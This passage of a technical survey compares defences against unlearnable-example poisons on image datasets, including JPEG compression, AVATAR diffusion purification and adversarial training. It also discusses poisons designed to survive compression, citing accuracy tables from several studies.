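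Liu, Zhao and Larson tested simple compression on twelve poisons and recovered an average clean accuracy of 81.73% on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues compared several JPEG qualities. Their results include NTGA, an older poison that uses a mathematical approximation of very wide networks as its crafting model:

| JPEG quality | Clean data | NTGA | REM | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78.52% | 76.39% | 78.04% | 77.55% |
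| 10 | 83.12% | 79.38% | 82.20% | 81.93% |
| 20 | 86.57% | 81.59% | 84.60% | 85.26% |
| 30 | 88.17% | 81.50% | 85.24% | 84.99% |

Training on MI-UE data compressed at quality 20 gives 85.26% accuracy, compared with 70.56% for adversarial training at 8/255. Lighter compression degrades the images less but also removes less of the poison, so the accuracy gap between clean data and MI-UE widens from one percentage point at quality 6 to three at quality 30.

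Compression takes very little computing, but it lowers accuracy on unpoisoned data. At quality 10, accuracy drops by about 11 points, two more than with adversarial training at 8/255. At quality 30, it drops by only about six.

A few poisons resist JPEG better. With PIL, accuracy was 76.71% after strong compression. Liu and colleagues suggest that PIL resists JPEG because a linear classifier can easily separate its noise patterns. But a linear classifier also fits 99% of error-minimizing noise and nearly 100% of MI-UE's noise, and JPEG removes both. The coarseness of the noise may be a better explanation. In another comparison, the most resistant poison uses random patterns arranged in square patches, and JPEG restored accuracy to only 69.03%. If a patch brightens a whole 8-by-8 block by 8 levels, the weight of the flat pattern changes by the full 64.

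### Diffusion purification

That comparison comes from Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, who propose a more elaborate way to clean the images. Their method, AVATAR, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing random noise. The learner first adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to a poisoned image $\tilde{x}$:

$$\bar{x}_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,\tilde{x} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\,\epsilon$$

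The factor $\alpha_{t^*}$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the number of steps $t^*$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in $t^*$ small steps, and the learner trains on the result.

Suppose $\alpha_{t^*}$ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The Gaussian noise then has a standard deviation of about 40 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, while the poison changes each value by at most 8. The noise hides most of the poison, but the shape of a cat is still visible. The diffusion model fills in the missing detail with what it has learned from other images, and if those images were clean, nothing it learned would lead it to put the poison back.

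Too few steps of added noise leave the poison in place, and too many change the picture itself. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that the amount of noise needed grows with the size of the poison, and conclude that imperceptible perturbations can't protect data. The proof doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it bounds the distance between the cleaned image and the original, and the poisoned image was already very close to the original. A small distance therefore can't show that the poison is gone. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

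Zhu and colleagues tested AVATAR and JPEG compression on the same poisons. The last column gives results for another cleaning method, which passes each image through a network that can keep only a limited amount of information (*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, 2024).

| Poison | Adversarial training, 8/255 | JPEG | AVATAR | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
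| None | 85.10% | 82.71% | 89.15% | 93.29% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 84.57% | 82.78% | 86.62% | 91.42% |
| REM | 85.99% | 82.59% | 86.28% | 86.38% |
| SEM | 85.99% | 81.86% | 87.30% | 88.55% |
| MI-UE | 70.56% | 81.35% | 86.18% | 84.86% |

JPEG compression and AVATAR brought accuracy above 80% for all eight poisons in this comparison. AVATAR lowers accuracy on clean data by about five points, roughly half as much as adversarial training at 8/255 does. Adversarial training at that radius already handles REM and SEM, so AVATAR improves on it by at most a point or so against those poisons, but it improves on it by almost 16 points against MI-UE. With any of these methods, accuracy under MI-UE remains at least eight points below that of standard training on clean data.

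The learner also has to clean the data only once, but must adversarially train every new network. With 100 denoising steps, one of the settings Dolatabadi and colleagues tried, each image takes 100 passes through the diffusion model. Adversarial training for 100 epochs with ten-step attacks takes 1,100 gradient computations per image. A diffusion model is usually larger than a ResNet-18, so the difference in time may be smaller than the difference in these counts.

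AVATAR needs a diffusion model, but a public one trained on roughly similar images seems to be enough. This matters because a learner who had clean CIFAR-10 images to train one on would already have the data that the poison was meant to protect. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that a ready-made model trained on small ImageNet pictures worked about as well as one trained on CIFAR-10. Even a model trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images helped, raising accuracy on one poison from 15.75% to 61.70%.

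The method worked less well on larger images. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, it restored accuracy on error-minimizing noise to 72.84%, compared with 80.05% for clean data, but raised accuracy on REM only from 13.28% to 39.79%. Fu and colleagues had obtained 41.66% on REM with adversarial training at 4/255 on the same subset, so neither defence worked well against REM there.

Neither JPEG nor AVATAR makes a model robust against attacks at test time, so a learner who needs robustness has to clean the images and then train adversarially on them. Dolatabadi and colleagues did this with training radii up to 4/255 and report that it works against REM. The evidence that it works is weaker for poisons that are effective at 8/255, because the comparison by Zhu and colleagues leaves out ADVIN, EntF and hypocritical perturbations, and EntF lost almost none of its effect when Wen combined adversarial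 training with JPEG compression.

### Poisons that anticipate compression

An attacker can include JPEG compression in the crafting process, much as REM includes random crops and flips. But JPEG rounds values, and a small change in the noise usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to step in. Attackers therefore use a differentiable version of JPEG, which replaces rounding with a smooth function.

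Liu, Zhao and Larson tested their own adaptive poisons and concluded that these did not counter compression satisfactorily. Three papers from 2026 report more encouraging results. One of them, *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, crafts its noise through differentiable JPEG at quality 75. Ordinary compression at that quality raised the accuracy of models trained on several other poisons by an average of 38%, but the new noise was about as effective with compression as without it. However, quality 75 is used for everyday photographs and discards far less information than quality 10, which removes MI-UE.

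*DiffUE* (2026) generates its poison with a diffusion autoencoder instead of optimizing pixel values directly. JPEG compression raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 10.79% to 17.22%, and two newer image formats, WebP and HEIC, had about the same effect. In the same test, accuracy after JPEG compression was 38.12% for REM and 32.92% for SEM, but Zhu and colleagues measured over 80% for both. The most likely explanation is that the *DiffUE* test used milder compression, in which case its result is weak evidence that the poison survives heavy compression.

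*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) has the boldest result. Its poison, FUSE, spreads noise over both coarse and fine patterns, so compression can't remove it by discarding fine detail. The paper reports that the learner's accuracy stays near random guessing over a wide range of JPEG qualities, even when the learner also filters out fine detail. This fits the earlier evidence that coarse noise survives best.

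A data owner needs poison that survives more than compression, because the learner can choose among defences after seeing the data. Diffusion purification is harder to anticipate than JPEG. To optimize noise against it, the owner would have to compute gradients through every denoising step and average them over the random noise that the learner adds first. In 2023, Dolatabadi and colleagues knew of no poison designed to survive purification. *DiffUE* uses a related kind of model to make its noise, but a poison that resists compression doesn't necessarily resist purification.

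### What the experiments have in common

Nearly all the detailed comparisons use CIFAR-10, whose small images have 3,072 values each. The ImageNet photographs in these experiments are 224 by 224 pixels and have 150,528 values each, so the same ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows noise with an ℓ2 norm seven times as large. That may be one reason why AVATAR struggled with REM on ImageNet, and it means that results on small images may not hold for the photographs people post. Attacks also take longer to compute on larger images. MI-UE takes 3.6 hours on CIFAR-10 and about 45 on the ImageNet subset.

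How far robust accuracy falls also depends on the dataset. ADVIN lowered it to below 1% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only from 27.18% to 11.52% on CIFAR-100. In Wang and colleagues' test with photographs of ten people, it fell from 43.81% to 22.69%.

Most researchers use a ResNet-18 both to craft the poison and as the learner's model, which favours the attacker. Some attacks transfer well to other architectures. An adversarially trained ResNet-34 and a MobileNet did about as badly on ADVIN as the ResNet-18 did, although a VGG-11 kept 67.34% clean accuracy. REM, however, failed to transfer to DenseNet-121. MI-UE worked on all of the many networks Zhu and colleagues tested, including vision transformers, but those tests used standard training.

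The learner in these experiments also starts from random parameters and trains on labelled images. Many practitioners instead start from a network already trained on a large collection of other images. Such a network already has useful features, so it may rely less on the noise when it is trained on poisoned images. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* includes an initial test with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. Zhu and colleagues tested SimCLR, a method that learns features from images without labels. Error-minimizing noise lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 91.71% on clean data to 89.54%, while a version of MI-UE adapted to this kind of training lowered it to 52.84%.

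The fixed poison radius of 8/255 also affects the results. Zhu and colleagues varied it between 4/255 and 16/255, but only under standard training, where MI-UE kept accuracy near 10% throughout. Under adversarial training, the ratio of the poison radius to the learner's radius matters more than either radius alone. REM and SEM look useless in the last column of the first table because the learner's radius matches the poison radius, but both work against the same learner when the poison radius is 16/255.
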